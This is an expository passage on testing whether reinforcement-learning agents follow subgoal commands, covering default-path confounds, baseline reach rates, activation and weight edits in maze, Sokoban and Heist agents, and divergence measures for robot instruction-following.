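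On larger maps, Keren and colleagues calculate the value with an ordinary planning program. The program plans for two imaginary agents, one for each goal, that set off together, and each step they take together counts as slightly less than a full step. The plan with the lowest total therefore keeps the pair together for as long as possible, and the number of steps before they split is the worst-case distinctiveness. The reduction must be small enough that each agent still takes a shortest route to its goal. With two goals, Keren and colleagues prove that any reduction below one divided by the length of the shorter journey is small enough. For the direct route and the route through B, that means less than a tenth of a step. The program also needs a way to record that the agent has visited B, because the final position is the same for both goals.

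All this assumes that the agent takes shortest routes, which much of the later work has tried to relax. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the measure to agents that behave suboptimally, whether on purpose or out of naivety. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* defines it by path cost instead of the number of steps, which suits environments where some moves are weighted more heavily than others. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) calculates it for a particular agent by taking that agent's path to each goal and counting the initial actions that all the paths share.

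It is better to choose the subgoal using shortest routes and to keep the agent's own paths for the result. An agent that ignores commands takes the same path under every command, so its paths match from the first action to the last, wherever the subgoal is. The overlap between those paths would then reflect the agent's failure to respond to commands, not the quality of the subgoal's placement.

### How surprising a visit would be

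Goal recognition can also be used to estimate, before any runs, how strongly a visit to a given subgoal would indicate obedience. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) kept a goal as a possible explanation only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observed actions. By that rule, a single visit to B proves that the agent is not simply heading for (10,5), but so does a single slip onto row 6.

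Their next version tolerates mistakes. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compare the cheapest way to reach a goal G that includes the observed behaviour O with the cheapest way that doesn't:

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = e^(−βΔ), where Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

The parameter β describes how strongly the agent prefers efficient routes. In a subgoal test, G is the terminal goal and O is a visit to the subgoal. An agent with no interest in the subgoal would still visit it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

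The shortest route through B takes 16 steps and the shortest route that avoids it takes 10, so Δ is 6. With β set to 1, the chance of an accidental visit to B is about 0.0025. The shortest route through A takes 10 steps, and stepping around A brings the total to 12, so Δ is −2 and the chance of an accidental visit is 0.88. If an obedient agent always reaches its subgoal, a visit to B multiplies the odds that the agent is obedient by about 400, while a visit to A multiplies them by 1.14.

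These figures depend heavily on β. If β is 0.5, the factor for B falls from about 400 to 21. Because β describes the agent rather than the map, an experimenter would have to fit it to baseline runs.

Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), simplify the calculation by subtracting the cost of the shortest route, whether or not that route includes the observed places. With a single observed place, their formula is the detour cost. They prove that it gives the same answer as the original unless every shortest route passes through the observed places. They call this a corner case of little relevance, and it never occurred in their randomly generated problems.

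The exception matters a great deal in subgoal tests because square A is an example of it. Square A and the corner (0,10) in the diagonal layout both have a detour cost of 0, although A is the worst possible subgoal and the corner is a good one. The original formula separates them, giving a Δ of −2 for A and 0 for the corner. The simpler formula does have a practical advantage, because two searches are enough to map the detour cost of every square, one for the distance from the start to each square and one for the distance from each square to the terminal goal.

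Neither formula can replace the default reach rate. For the corner, Δ is 0, which gives an accidental visit a probability of one half whatever the value of β, but a deaf agent that chooses evenly among the shortest routes visits the corner only once in 184,756 runs on average. Ramírez and Geffner explain that their model does not add up the probabilities of equally good plans. If a goal has four such plans and only one fits the observation, the model gives the observation a probability of one half, while counting the plans gives one quarter. Δ is useful for listing candidates, but baseline runs are needed to choose which ones to keep.

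### Choosing the subgoals

The selection can go as follows.

1. Set an upper bound on p0, such as 5 per cent, before looking at any runs.
2. Estimate p0 for every candidate from the baseline runs and keep those whose upper confidence limit is below the bound. A candidate that no run has visited needs at least 59 runs to meet a bound of 5 per cent.
3. Check that the agent can reach each remaining candidate from the starting state.
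4. Check that it can continue from there to the terminal goal within the time limit.
5. Group the survivors by detour cost, command several from each group, and start with the cheapest.
6. Run a fresh batch of baseline runs for the chosen subgoals, since the first batch helped to select them.

Neither layout so far is suitable for step 5. In the row 5 layout, visiting any square off the default path lengthens the route. In the diagonal layout, no square does this, because all 121 lie on some shortest route between the corners. A start at (0,3) and a terminal goal at (10,7) give a mixture. The shortest route takes 14 steps, and 55 squares lie on at least one route of that length. If the agent's default path goes right along row 3 and then up column 10, it covers 15 of those squares, and the agent could visit any one of the other 40 without extra steps. Visiting one of the remaining 66 squares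 adds 2, 4 or 6 steps.

With this layout the experimenter can vary the detour cost while keeping the separation the same:

| Subgoal | Detour cost | Separation | Steps from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,7) | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| (7,8) | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| (8,9) | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| (9,10) | 6 | 4 | 16 |

Suppose the agent reaches (6,7) in 90 per cent of commanded runs and (9,10) in 20 per cent, and never visits either by default. This could mean that it obeys less often when obeying requires a longer detour. But (9,10) is also six steps further from the start than (6,7), as the last column shows, so an agent that tries to follow every command but gets lost on long journeys could produce the same figures.

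### Refusing and being unable

The selection procedure makes it harder to tell whether an agent ignored a command or lacked the skill to carry it out. It selects places that the agent rarely visits, where the agent has usually had the least practice. Lee (2022) found that an agent trained to follow user-defined subgoals could reach almost none that it had not visited in training.

At a minimum, the experimenter should run the agent from the same starting state with the subgoal as its only destination, so that it gives up nothing by going there. Suppose the agent reaches (9,10) in 95 per cent of these check runs but in only 20 per cent of commanded runs. It clearly has the skill, so something about combining the subgoal with the terminal goal must explain the difference. If it reaches (9,10) in only 22 per cent of the check runs, it is doing about as well under the command as it can, and the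 low commanded rate is not evidence of disobedience. The experimenter should have rejected such a subgoal at step 3.

An agent that passes this check can go to (9,10), but it may still not understand "by way of (9,10)". Subgoals that require only a short detour can test this. If the agent goes by way of (6,7) when told to, it can evidently handle that wording, so the experimenter can rule out the wording as the reason it misses (9,10).

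Some agents can't be given a new destination. An experimenter can instead start such an agent close to the subgoal, or block its default route so that it can reach the terminal goal only through the subgoal. These checks are weaker, because the first shows only that the agent can cover part of the route, and the second shows only that it can take the route when no other is open. An experimenter with access to the agent's internal activity can also edit that activity to test whether the agent can reach the subgoal.

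The return journey needs its own check. In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025) studied agents that follow a sequence of goals but know only the current one. If that goal leaves part of the state open, the agent may reach it in a state from which it can't reach the next goal. For instance, a robot told to reach a doorway may arrive too fast and facing the wrong way. In most of the paper's navigation and pole-balancing tasks, telling the agent both its current goal and the one after it made learning more stable and efficient.

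The experimenter should test the return from the states in which the agent actually arrives at the subgoal, including its speed and direction, rather than from a standstill there. Otherwise, an agent that follows the subgoal and then gets stuck might look as if it had abandoned its terminal objective. This problem doesn't arise in a simple grid, where the agent's position is the whole state.

The experimenter can also use these check runs to calculate a detour cost for agents that have no map. Suppose the agent that has to fix a failing test and update a changelog needs 12 tool calls to fix the test alone, 3 to update the changelog alone, and 12 to fix the test once the changelog is updated. The detour cost is 3 + 12 − 12 = 3 calls. Separation has no obvious equivalent here, so the experimenter has to rely on p0.

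### Lee's two papers

In *Learning user-defined sub-goals using memory editing in reinforcement learning*, the first of Lee's two 2022 papers, the subgoals the agent missed were ones that required zig-zags or long returns. In an open grid, visiting a single subgoal adds no steps to the shortest path if the subgoal lies within the rectangle that has the start and the target at opposite corners. Zig-zags and long returns do add steps, so the results fit an agent that follows subgoals when doing so adds few or no steps.

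A lack of skill would explain the missed subgoals equally well as a failure to follow subgoals, because subgoals that take extra effort to reach also tend to be unfamiliar to the agent. Test runs with each missed subgoal as the only destination would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

The same paper has better evidence that the agent responded to its subgoals. Lee plotted the probability of each action at the starting point for different subgoal positions. The agent was more likely to go left the further left the subgoal was, and more likely to go up the further up it was. The default path can't explain this, because only the subgoal changed. However, the evidence covers only the agent's decision at the starting point, and Lee usually found the pattern only in areas that the agent had visited.

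In the second paper, *A Fully Controllable Agent in the Path Planning using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Lee aimed to remove this restriction. The training target lay up and to the left of the start, so an agent that learned from its own journeys mostly learned to go up and left. Lee therefore used a separate module to estimate which action would have undone each step, which produced a reversed journey for every real one. A network dedicated to subgoals learned from both, while the original policy network still learned only how to reach the target.

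The test scenarios were much harder than those in the first paper. In some, Lee swapped the start and the target, so the agent had to travel against the direction of its training. Others were round trips, where the start and the terminal goal are the same place, so d(start, goal) is 0 and the entire journey counts as a detour. An agent with a habit of going up and left could not complete a round trip. Lee reports that the agent reached all its subgoals and then the target in 20 additional scenarios, including subgoals that the policy network had never visited. Lee therefore describes the agent as the first path-planning agent to be fully under control.

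A failed version of the agent best illustrates why placement matters. When Lee trained the subgoal network on forward journeys only, the agent tried to go left even though its subgoals lay to the right. The subgoal network had learned the policy network's default path from the training data. If Lee had placed those subgoals on the left, the same agent might have run into some of them and seemed to be partly following them. Another version, in which one network learned both the target and the two-way subgoals, drifted to the right regardless and sometimes moved off the grid. Subgoals on the right could have made that version seem better at following them than it was.

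Both papers map where the agent went without subgoals, and the second paper uses subgoals that lie off the mapped path. These are two of the controls that a subgoal test needs. But the second paper's maps show where the policy network went, while the subgoal network received the subgoals. The maps are therefore a baseline for a different agent, even though both networks were trained on the same journeys. Giving the subgoal network the final target as its only goal would have been a closer comparison.

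Neither paper gives a default reach rate for each subgoal. This matters more in scenarios where the agent covers a lot of ground than in the round trips and reversed routes, which it is unlikely to complete by accident. Over the 20 scenarios, the agent took 411 steps on average to reach the target, or 338 when Lee penalised long routes during training. The longer an agent wanders, the more squares it crosses by accident, and Lee does not compare these step counts with the shortest routes through the subgoals. Lee also judged departures from the default path by eye from plotted routes, without measuring them.

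The detours may also have had little effect on the agent's reward. In the grid, Lee rewarded the agent only for reaching the target and notes that it therefore had no need to take the shortest path. A long journey through several subgoals shows that the agent could follow them, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would do so if delays greatly reduced its reward.

The second paper's other environment was a four-stage game with more reward at stake. The agent had to pick up a key, worth 10 points, before it could use a door worth 100. Lee gave the agent two subgoals per stage, followed by the key and the door as further subgoals. Reaching the key or the door doesn't show obedience, because an agent that has learned the game visits both anyway. The other two subgoals are a fairer test. When the key was close by, the agent was sometimes drawn to the key before reaching the subgoal. Lee concludes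 that the agent was only partly controllable in this environment.

A subgoal next to the key is close to a competent agent's default path, which runs through the key. Going to the subgoal first would also have required only a short detour. The failures could mean that the key's reward outweighed the command, or that the network had trouble distinguishing two nearby places. Moving the subgoal away from the key in steps, while keeping the detour the same length, would show how far the key's influence extends.

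## Default-path comparisons in studies that edit an agent from inside

Most trained agents have no input for a subgoal. To redirect such an agent, an experimenter can change its *activations* (the numbers its network computes from each observation) or replace some of its *weights* (the numbers fixed by training). The experimenter uses this edit in place of a subgoal command and leaves it out of baseline runs.

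The default-path confound applies to edits in the same way. An edit meant to send the deaf agent in the 11 by 11 grid to (5,5) would seem to succeed even if it did nothing. An edit can also move an agent off its default path without directing it anywhere in particular, as unrelated sentences did to some robots, so it is useful to compare the edit with a random one of the same size.

### A maze agent that favours one corner

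*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The agent starts at the bottom left, and during training the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes continues towards the top right corner.

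Its default therefore depends on the maze. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, the agent got the cheese about 71 per cent of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82 per cent accuracy.

Halfway through the network, each observation has become 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with high values wherever the cheese was. In one of these, channel 55, they set the number at the position matching a maze square of their choice to +5.5. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although they had changed only one of the 32,768 numbers.

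They also copied all eleven channels from one maze into another. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 11 per cent is a baseline for how much copying itself disturbs the agent, so the cheese's position probably accounts for most of the 40 per cent.

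A changed move isn't necessarily a move towards the target, though. In examples where the copied channels put the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. If Mini and colleagues had only tried targets at the top right, they would have seen the agent arrive and might have attributed this to the edit rather than to the agent's habit of going there.

### A score for every square

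To measure how well their edits worked across a whole maze, Mini and colleagues defined the *normalized path probability* of a square. The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path leads to each square. If that path has n steps, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent makes the right move at each step:

score = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)]^(1/n)

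Here sᵢ is a square on the path and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of the move from it to the next square. If a path has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.324 and the score is its cube root, 0.69. Taking the root stops distant squares from scoring low just because they are distant. A path on which every move has a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 whatever its length.

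Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from each maze and mapped this score under four conditions:

- The agent is unedited. This map is the baseline, and its scores are highest near the route from the bottom left to the top right.
- The experimenters edit channel 55 to target each square in turn.
- They edit all eleven channels to target each square in turn, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each channel.
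- They leave the network alone and put real cheese on each square in turn.

Editing eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese worked best. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must also track cheese outside the eleven channels. Moving the cheese is also a useful check on ability, because it shows which squares the agent can head for when it has an ordinary reason to.

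On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 with the channel 55 edit and 0.695 with edits to all eleven channels. Mini and colleagues show the results for the unedited agent and for moving the cheese only as coloured maps, without matching averages. The 0.647 includes squares along the agent's usual route, which would score well without the edit, so we can't tell how much of it comes from the edit.

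Mini and colleagues' analysis of distance has a better control. Across 100 mazes, they edited seven of the eleven channels and grouped the target squares by their distance from the path to the top right corner. The average score was about 0.9 for squares on that path, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The unedited agent's score also falls with distance, so this drop alone doesn't show that the edit gets weaker. They therefore divided each edited score by the unedited score for the same square. The average ratio was highest near the path, at about 5, and fell with distance but stayed above 1.

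That is good evidence that the edit has an effect beyond the agent's habit. But the edit could still have made some squares harder to reach, since the ratio is above 1 only on average.

### What a geometric mean hides

The score can also make an agent look much more likely to arrive than it is. Raising the score to the power n undoes the root and gives the probability that the agent goes straight to a square.

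| Score | 5-step path | 10-step path | 20-step path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.695 | 16% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| 0.647 | 11% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

These figures show that a respectable score can go with a low arrival rate for a distant square. They aren't the arrival rates for the two edits, because 0.647 and 0.695 are averages over squares with different scores and path lengths.

Ratios have the same problem. Suppose an edit raises the score of a square 20 steps away from 0.2 to 0.3, a ratio of 1.5. The agent's chance of going straight there becomes about 3,300 times as large but is still only about 1 in 30 billion, so measured by that chance, the edit has produced practically no excess compliance.

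However, an agent can also stand still or turn back and still reach the target later. For example, an agent that makes the right move half the time at each of 20 steps, and otherwise waits, scores 0.5. It almost never goes straight to the target, but it will almost certainly arrive within 100 steps. Another agent makes 19 of the moves with certainty but takes the right branch at a fork only 1 per cent of the time. It scores higher, at 0.79, although it nearly always goes somewhere else.

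For this maze agent, an experimenter could calculate the reach rates directly. The network has no memory, so its probabilities depend only on what it currently sees. Let hₖ(s) be the chance of reaching the target within k steps from square s. It equals 1 at the target, and h₀ is 0 everywhere else. For every other square,

hₖ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × hₖ₋₁(s′)

where s′ is the square that move a leads to. Starting from k = 1 and working up to the time limit gives p1 if π is the edited policy and p0 if it is the unedited one. Subtracting them gives the excess compliance for each square, which is easier to interpret than a ratio of geometric means.

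### Sending a Sokoban agent the long way round

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to change the plans a Sokoban agent forms before it moves. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to read two things about each square from the network's activations: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". Each answer has a vector in the probe, and adding that vector to a square's activations pushes the network towards representing that answer.

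The study used 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route, so the long route adds steps to its default path and has a default reach rate near zero.

An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, Bush and colleagues also made edits with vectors of a similar size taken from randomly initialised probes. The table gives the percentage of successful edits at each of the network's three layers, averaged over five probes.

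| Layer | Walking: trained | Walking: random | Pushing: trained | Pushing: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors worked better than random ones in every case, so their content mattered. But random vectors also made the agent go the long way about 30 per cent of the time at most layers. For walking, the trained edit to layer 3 raised the rate by nearly 99 percentage points compared with no edit, and by 71 compared with a random edit. For pushing at layer 1, the trained edit's advantage over a random edit was only 25 points.

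A random vector may have this effect because the random edits were in the same places as the trained ones, including every square of the short route. Disturbing those squares may make the agent avoid that route, and these levels have only one other. The results also varied widely between random probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points for walking, so five probes give only a rough estimate of the random rate.

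### Blocking a route or pointing to one

Each of these edits had two parts. One added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route at every step of the run. The other added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along that route.

Blocking one route and pointing to another support different claims. If an experimenter blocks the short route and the agent takes the long one, the agent has responded to the block, but it may have found the long route through its own planning, as it would if someone built a wall. To show that the agent goes where the edit points, the experimenter needs to compare blocking and pointing together against blocking alone. Suppose the agent took the long route at the following rates (the figures are invented).

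| | No direction added | Direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Short route open | 0% | 20% |
| Short route blocked | 85% | 95% |

The full edit would succeed 95 per cent of the time, but adding the direction to the block would account for only 10 points of that. Because the block changes the agent's default path, the baseline for the direction needs to be the agent with only the block in place.

Bush and colleagues tested the parts of the edit separately. Adding a direction without the block worked less well in both sets of levels, but the drop was much larger for walking than for pushing. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, and does this less when planning routes for boxes. So although the full edit had higher success rates for walking, the evidence that the agent goes where the edit points is stronger for pushing.

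*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which analyses a similar Sokoban network, describes a mechanism that could explain this. The network builds plans outwards from the boxes and the goals. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values there spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which allows another plan to replace it. If the "never" vector has a similar effect, the edit removes one plan and the network itself produces the replacement.

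The maze agent gives another example of an edit that removes one influence on behaviour and leaves the agent to follow its default path. Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at a fork, and it often carried on towards the top right instead. The agent tends to go there when it sees no cheese, so it would be misleading to say that the edit steered it to the corner. Adding the vector had no effect, though it might have been expected to attract the agent to the cheese more strongly.

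A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, shows blocking and redirection in the same agent. It uses Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the unedited agent still took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

Setting activations to zero in three of the arms sent the agent to the fourth in every test. It still avoided the edited arms when the objects swapped places, so this edit repels the agent from places rather than attracting it to an object. The default path also matters here, because if the blue key is in the unedited arm, the agent would usually have gone there without any edit.

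Another edit added the same number to every activation in a layer. With +4.8 added in one of the later layers, the agent took the green key first in 94 per cent of runs. Without the edit it took the blue key first in 93 per cent, so its default rate for green was at most 7 per cent, and the increase is at least 87 points. With −5.8 added, it took the red key first in 52 per cent of runs. These are the best results from a sweep over many values, so they are probably slightly inflated, but not nearly enough to explain such large effects. The bigger limitation is that nobody could have predicted which number would lead to which key.

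### Levels the agent can't solve by default

Bush and colleagues also edited the agent to help it. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor, which seals off another box that the agent needs to reach. The agent solved none of these levels by default, but it solved many of them when the researchers added directions to its plan, such as one for entering the corridor.

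None of the 200 baseline runs succeeded, so the default path seems unlikely to explain the solutions. But the 200 levels are 25 designs, each in eight orientations. If all eight versions of a design always gave the same result, the upper limit on p0 for levels of this kind would be about 11 per cent rather than 1.5 per cent.

The comparison with random edits is more important. At layer 2, adding only a direction for the box did no better than adding a random vector, while adding only a direction for the agent worked very well. A random edit might help by making the agent hesitate, which would give it more time to plan. The agent solves most of these levels if the experimenters first make it stand still for a few steps. Recording the step on which the agent first moves would show whether an edit worked this way.

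### Edits that leave the agent on its usual route

Edits can also fail in a way that is detectable only by comparison with a baseline. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with an upper and a lower route to the same goal, then used several methods to steer them toward one route or the other. The table gives the percentage of runs that took the requested route.

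| Edit | Asked for upper | Asked for lower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 57 |
| Random | 45 | 57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 41 | 52 |
| COAST | 49 | 51 |
| K-Steer | 45 | 56 |
| Policy gradient steering | 82 | 83 |
| Fine-tuning | 86 | 92 |

The agent takes the lower route 56 per cent of the time with K-Steer and 57 per cent of the time with no edit. Without the no-edit figure, K-Steer's result could be mistaken for weak control. The three existing steering methods, in the middle of the table, produce nearly the same results as no edit or a random edit.

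Poupart and colleagues explain why, using contrastive activation addition as the example. This method averages the activations from runs on the upper route, does the same for the lower route, and adds the difference between the averages to the network. Their agent's activations depend only on what it currently observes. At the fork, it sees the same thing whichever way it is about to go, so its activations there are identical. Any difference in the averages therefore comes from squares the agent reaches after choosing. The resulting vector describes being on the upper route and doesn't help get the agent to take it.

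Their own method uses actions instead. For each recorded move, it calculates how the activations must change to make that move more likely. It then averages these changes, giving more weight to moves that led to the requested route and negative weight to moves that led to the other. The activations at the fork are the same for both routes but the moves differ, so the method can tell the routes apart.

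This explanation applies to edits built by sorting an agent's ordinary runs by where they ended up, but not to the cheese vector, whose two observations already differ before the agent moves. A classifier may predict an agent's destination very accurately just by detecting how far the agent has moved along its default path, and adding the classifier's vector to the network may then do nothing.

### Transplanting weights

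An experiment in Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, had a similar problem. Probes on the agent's activations could predict which goal it was pursuing, but probes given only the game screen's contents did just as well. Adding the activation probes' vectors to the agent's activations didn't redirect it.

The experimenters had more success changing the agent's weights. They trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights back into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the roughly 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the copy did.

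One study plotted the agent's average return (total reward per run) against the share of weights transplanted. The agent is unedited at 0 per cent, so that point is the baseline, and the rise from it is the effect of the transplant. The baseline matters because most of the new rewards were for tasks that the agent had already learned were useful.

The curves show that a small set of weights can make a familiar behaviour more common. The experiment didn't include a goal the agent had never learned, so it can't show that the agent would pursue one. The curves also don't show that the agent would go out of its way for a particular cow, because the return adds up everything in a run. An agent could earn more by attacking every cow it meets on its usual route, or by surviving longer. The experimenters lean towards the view that the transplants strengthened existing reflexes rather than redirecting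 any long-term planning.

A subgoal test with a cow placed well away from the default path could help settle this. Transplanting weights from a copy that had learned to gather coal would make a good contrast. If those weights sent the agent to the cow just as often, the transplant would be changing how much the agent wanders rather than what it looks for.

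## Measuring how far the commanded path departs from the default

A reach rate doesn't count partial responses, such as a climb to (5,7), so an experimenter also needs to measure how far commanded runs depart from baseline runs. The experimenter can compare the agent's choice of action in one state, the path of a whole run, or the places the agent occupies over many runs. Each comparison can miss a change that another detects.

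### Choices in the same state

The effect of a command in one state is the difference between two lists of action probabilities. The *total variation distance* adds up the differences and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

The distance runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no action in common. In an earlier example, an agent at (0,5) went right with probability 0.90 and up with probability 0.05, and a command to visit B changed these to 0.60 and 0.35. The other two probabilities stayed the same, so the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30.

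The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each list with the average of the two, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σₐ p(a) log₂[p(a)/m(a)] + ½ Σₐ q(a) log₂[q(a)/m(a)]

For the same example it is 0.11 bits. Suppose the experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give the command, and a colleague sees only the agent's next move. The toss carries one bit of information, and the move reveals 0.11 bits of it on average.

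Both measures require the agent to be in the same state under both inputs, but a commanded run and a baseline run soon reach different states. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee solved this by controlling the agent's path. They gave an agent written instructions for the first part of a route through a building, moved it along that part regardless of what it chose, and recorded its probabilities for the next move. They then repeated this with one more sentence added to the instructions. For sentences about direction, they kept only places with at least one exit in the named direction and at least two elsewhere, since an agent with only one exit would take it regardless of the instructions.

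Yang and colleagues' results on stopping are confounded by the agent's default path. The agent stopped with probability 0.72 when the added sentence told it to, but it also stopped with probability 0.65 when the instructions simply ended. Most of the 0.72 therefore reflects the agent's tendency to stop when its instructions end. In a third condition, where the instructions continued to the next step of the route, the probability of stopping was about 0.36 lower. So the agent uses its instructions to decide when to stop, but an explicit order to stop makes it only slightly more likely to do so.

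### Switching a robot's instruction mid-task

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, apply the same kind of comparison to robots whose instructions change partway through a task. They measure the *conditional mutual information* between the action A and the instruction L in a state s:

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L)

This is the quantity that Lian and colleagues' inequality limits, measured in a single state and expressed as a drop in uncertainty about the action. With two equally likely instructions, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Estimating it takes little compute, because the experimenter can sample a few dozen actions in each state without finishing any run.

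A more laborious alternative is to start the robot on one task, switch the instruction, and see whether it completes the new task. Chen and colleagues did this with ten tasks that share one scene, switching at many points and making ten runs for each combination. All three published models they tested completed over 90 per cent of the tasks when they had the right instruction from the start. After a switch, success fell to 25 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, 30 per cent for MolmoACT and 40 per cent for π0.5. The mutual information correlated with success after a switch at r = 0.74 across models and training methods, and above 0.9 among variants of π0.5.

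Chen and colleagues also define a *steerability coverage ratio* for a pair of tasks. It is the number of states from which the robot can switch successfully in both directions, divided by the number from which it can complete at least one of the two tasks. If 100 states allow at least one task and 40 of them allow switching in both directions, the ratio is 0.40. States that allow only one task stay in the denominator, so a low ratio can result from a lack of skill as well as from ignoring commands.

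They prove that the ratio can't exceed the share of states in which the mutual information reaches a threshold of ½ε² nats. They assume that instructions shift the action probabilities by a total variation of at least ε in every state where switching works. With ε = 0.30, the threshold is 0.045 nats, or about 0.065 bits.

The default path can break that assumption. If a robot always puts an apple and then a banana on a tray, as Fang and colleagues' robot often did, both "put the apple on the tray" and "put the banana on the tray" succeed from every early state. The coverage ratio is based on success, so it is high in those states even though the instruction has no effect. The mutual information is based on actions, so it is zero and reveals the confound.

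The assumption can also fail for an obedient agent on its way to B, because its first five moves may be the same with and without the command. Finding no difference between the commanded and default paths in one state is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignores commands.

Training can also produce an agent that performs tasks well but responds poorly to new instructions. A real robot arm trained on ordinary demonstrations of four kitchen tasks succeeded 90 per cent of the time on single tasks, but only 33 per cent of the time after a switch between tasks. When Chen and colleagues added examples of moving from one task to another, success after a switch rose to 73 per cent, while single-task success was 85 per cent.

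### Nudging the goal

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* measures one kind of goal sensitivity with the *goal Jacobian*, ∂μ/∂g, where μ is the policy's average action and g is the goal. According to the paper, this is a local probe and doesn't estimate mutual information.

The distance to the goal can by itself change the Jacobian. Suppose a robot always moves 1 centimetre per step straight towards its goal. If the goal is 10 centimetres ahead and the experimenter shifts it 1 centimetre to the side, the robot's next step shifts by about 0.1 centimetres. If the goal is 100 centimetres ahead, the same shift changes the step by only about 0.01 centimetres. The robot follows its goal equally well in both cases, so sensitivities are comparable only at matched distances, which is how the paper compares them.

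Low sensitivity can also be the right response. Before a robot has grasped a cube, a small change in where the cube should end up needn't affect the robot's next movement. The paper addresses policies trained on distant goals, which barely respond even to nearby ones. A robot can move three objects in six different orders and end with the same arrangement, so the final arrangement gives almost no information about which object to move first. A network trained on many such goals can do well by relying on the current scene instead of the goal.

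To reverse this, the researchers trained a long-range policy to copy how a short-range policy's actions vary with the current state. This also made the policy more sensitive to its goal. Its success rate rose from 40 to 57 per cent on tasks with two cubes and from 4 to 30 per cent on tasks with three, which suggests that the lost sensitivity had hurt the policy's performance.

### Why a changed choice may not change the route

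An agent can respond strongly to a command in one state and still end up where it would have gone without the command. Suppose the command raises the chance of going up from (0,5) as before, but the agent always steps back down from row 6. The total variation at the starting square is 0.30, but the agent never reaches row 7. A command can also change the destination every time even though the average total variation is small. Suppose a maze has 20 squares on the way to a single fork, and the command has no effect until the last square, where it reverses the agent's turn. The average total variation is then 0.05.

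There is a mathematical link between the two levels, but it is loose and works in one direction only. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, use a standard result in which d(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted by a factor γ:

Σₛ |d₁(s) − d₀(s)| ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)] × largest TV in any state

If a command barely changes the agent's choices in any state, the agent will visit roughly the same states as it would by default. A large change in some states doesn't guarantee either a similar or a different path. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the largest total variation between the commanded and default policies in any state by 198. The distance being bounded is at most 2, so the bound is informative only when that variation is below about 0.01.

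The same paper's experiments include both extremes. Hossain and colleagues steered trained policies, which they could not alter, by blending in the action probabilities of a second policy that did take a goal. In two simulated mazes, several steering methods changed the agent's actions, but none got it to the goal, because the original policy couldn't solve the mazes either. In a walking task, the original policy scored about 4,920. Giving the second policy a weight of just 10 per cent cut the score to 78, and the runs ended early.

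### Distances between whole paths

A path-level measure includes these knock-on effects. The *Hausdorff distance* between paths P and Q is the greatest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on the other:

H(P, Q) = max { maxₚ min_q d(p, q), max_q minₚ d(p, q) }

For example, a commanded run might go along row 5 to (5,5), climb to B at (5,8), come back down and continue to (10,5). Its farthest point from the default path is B, three steps away. Every square of the default path also lies on the commanded path, so the distance in the other direction is 0, and the larger of the two distances is 3.

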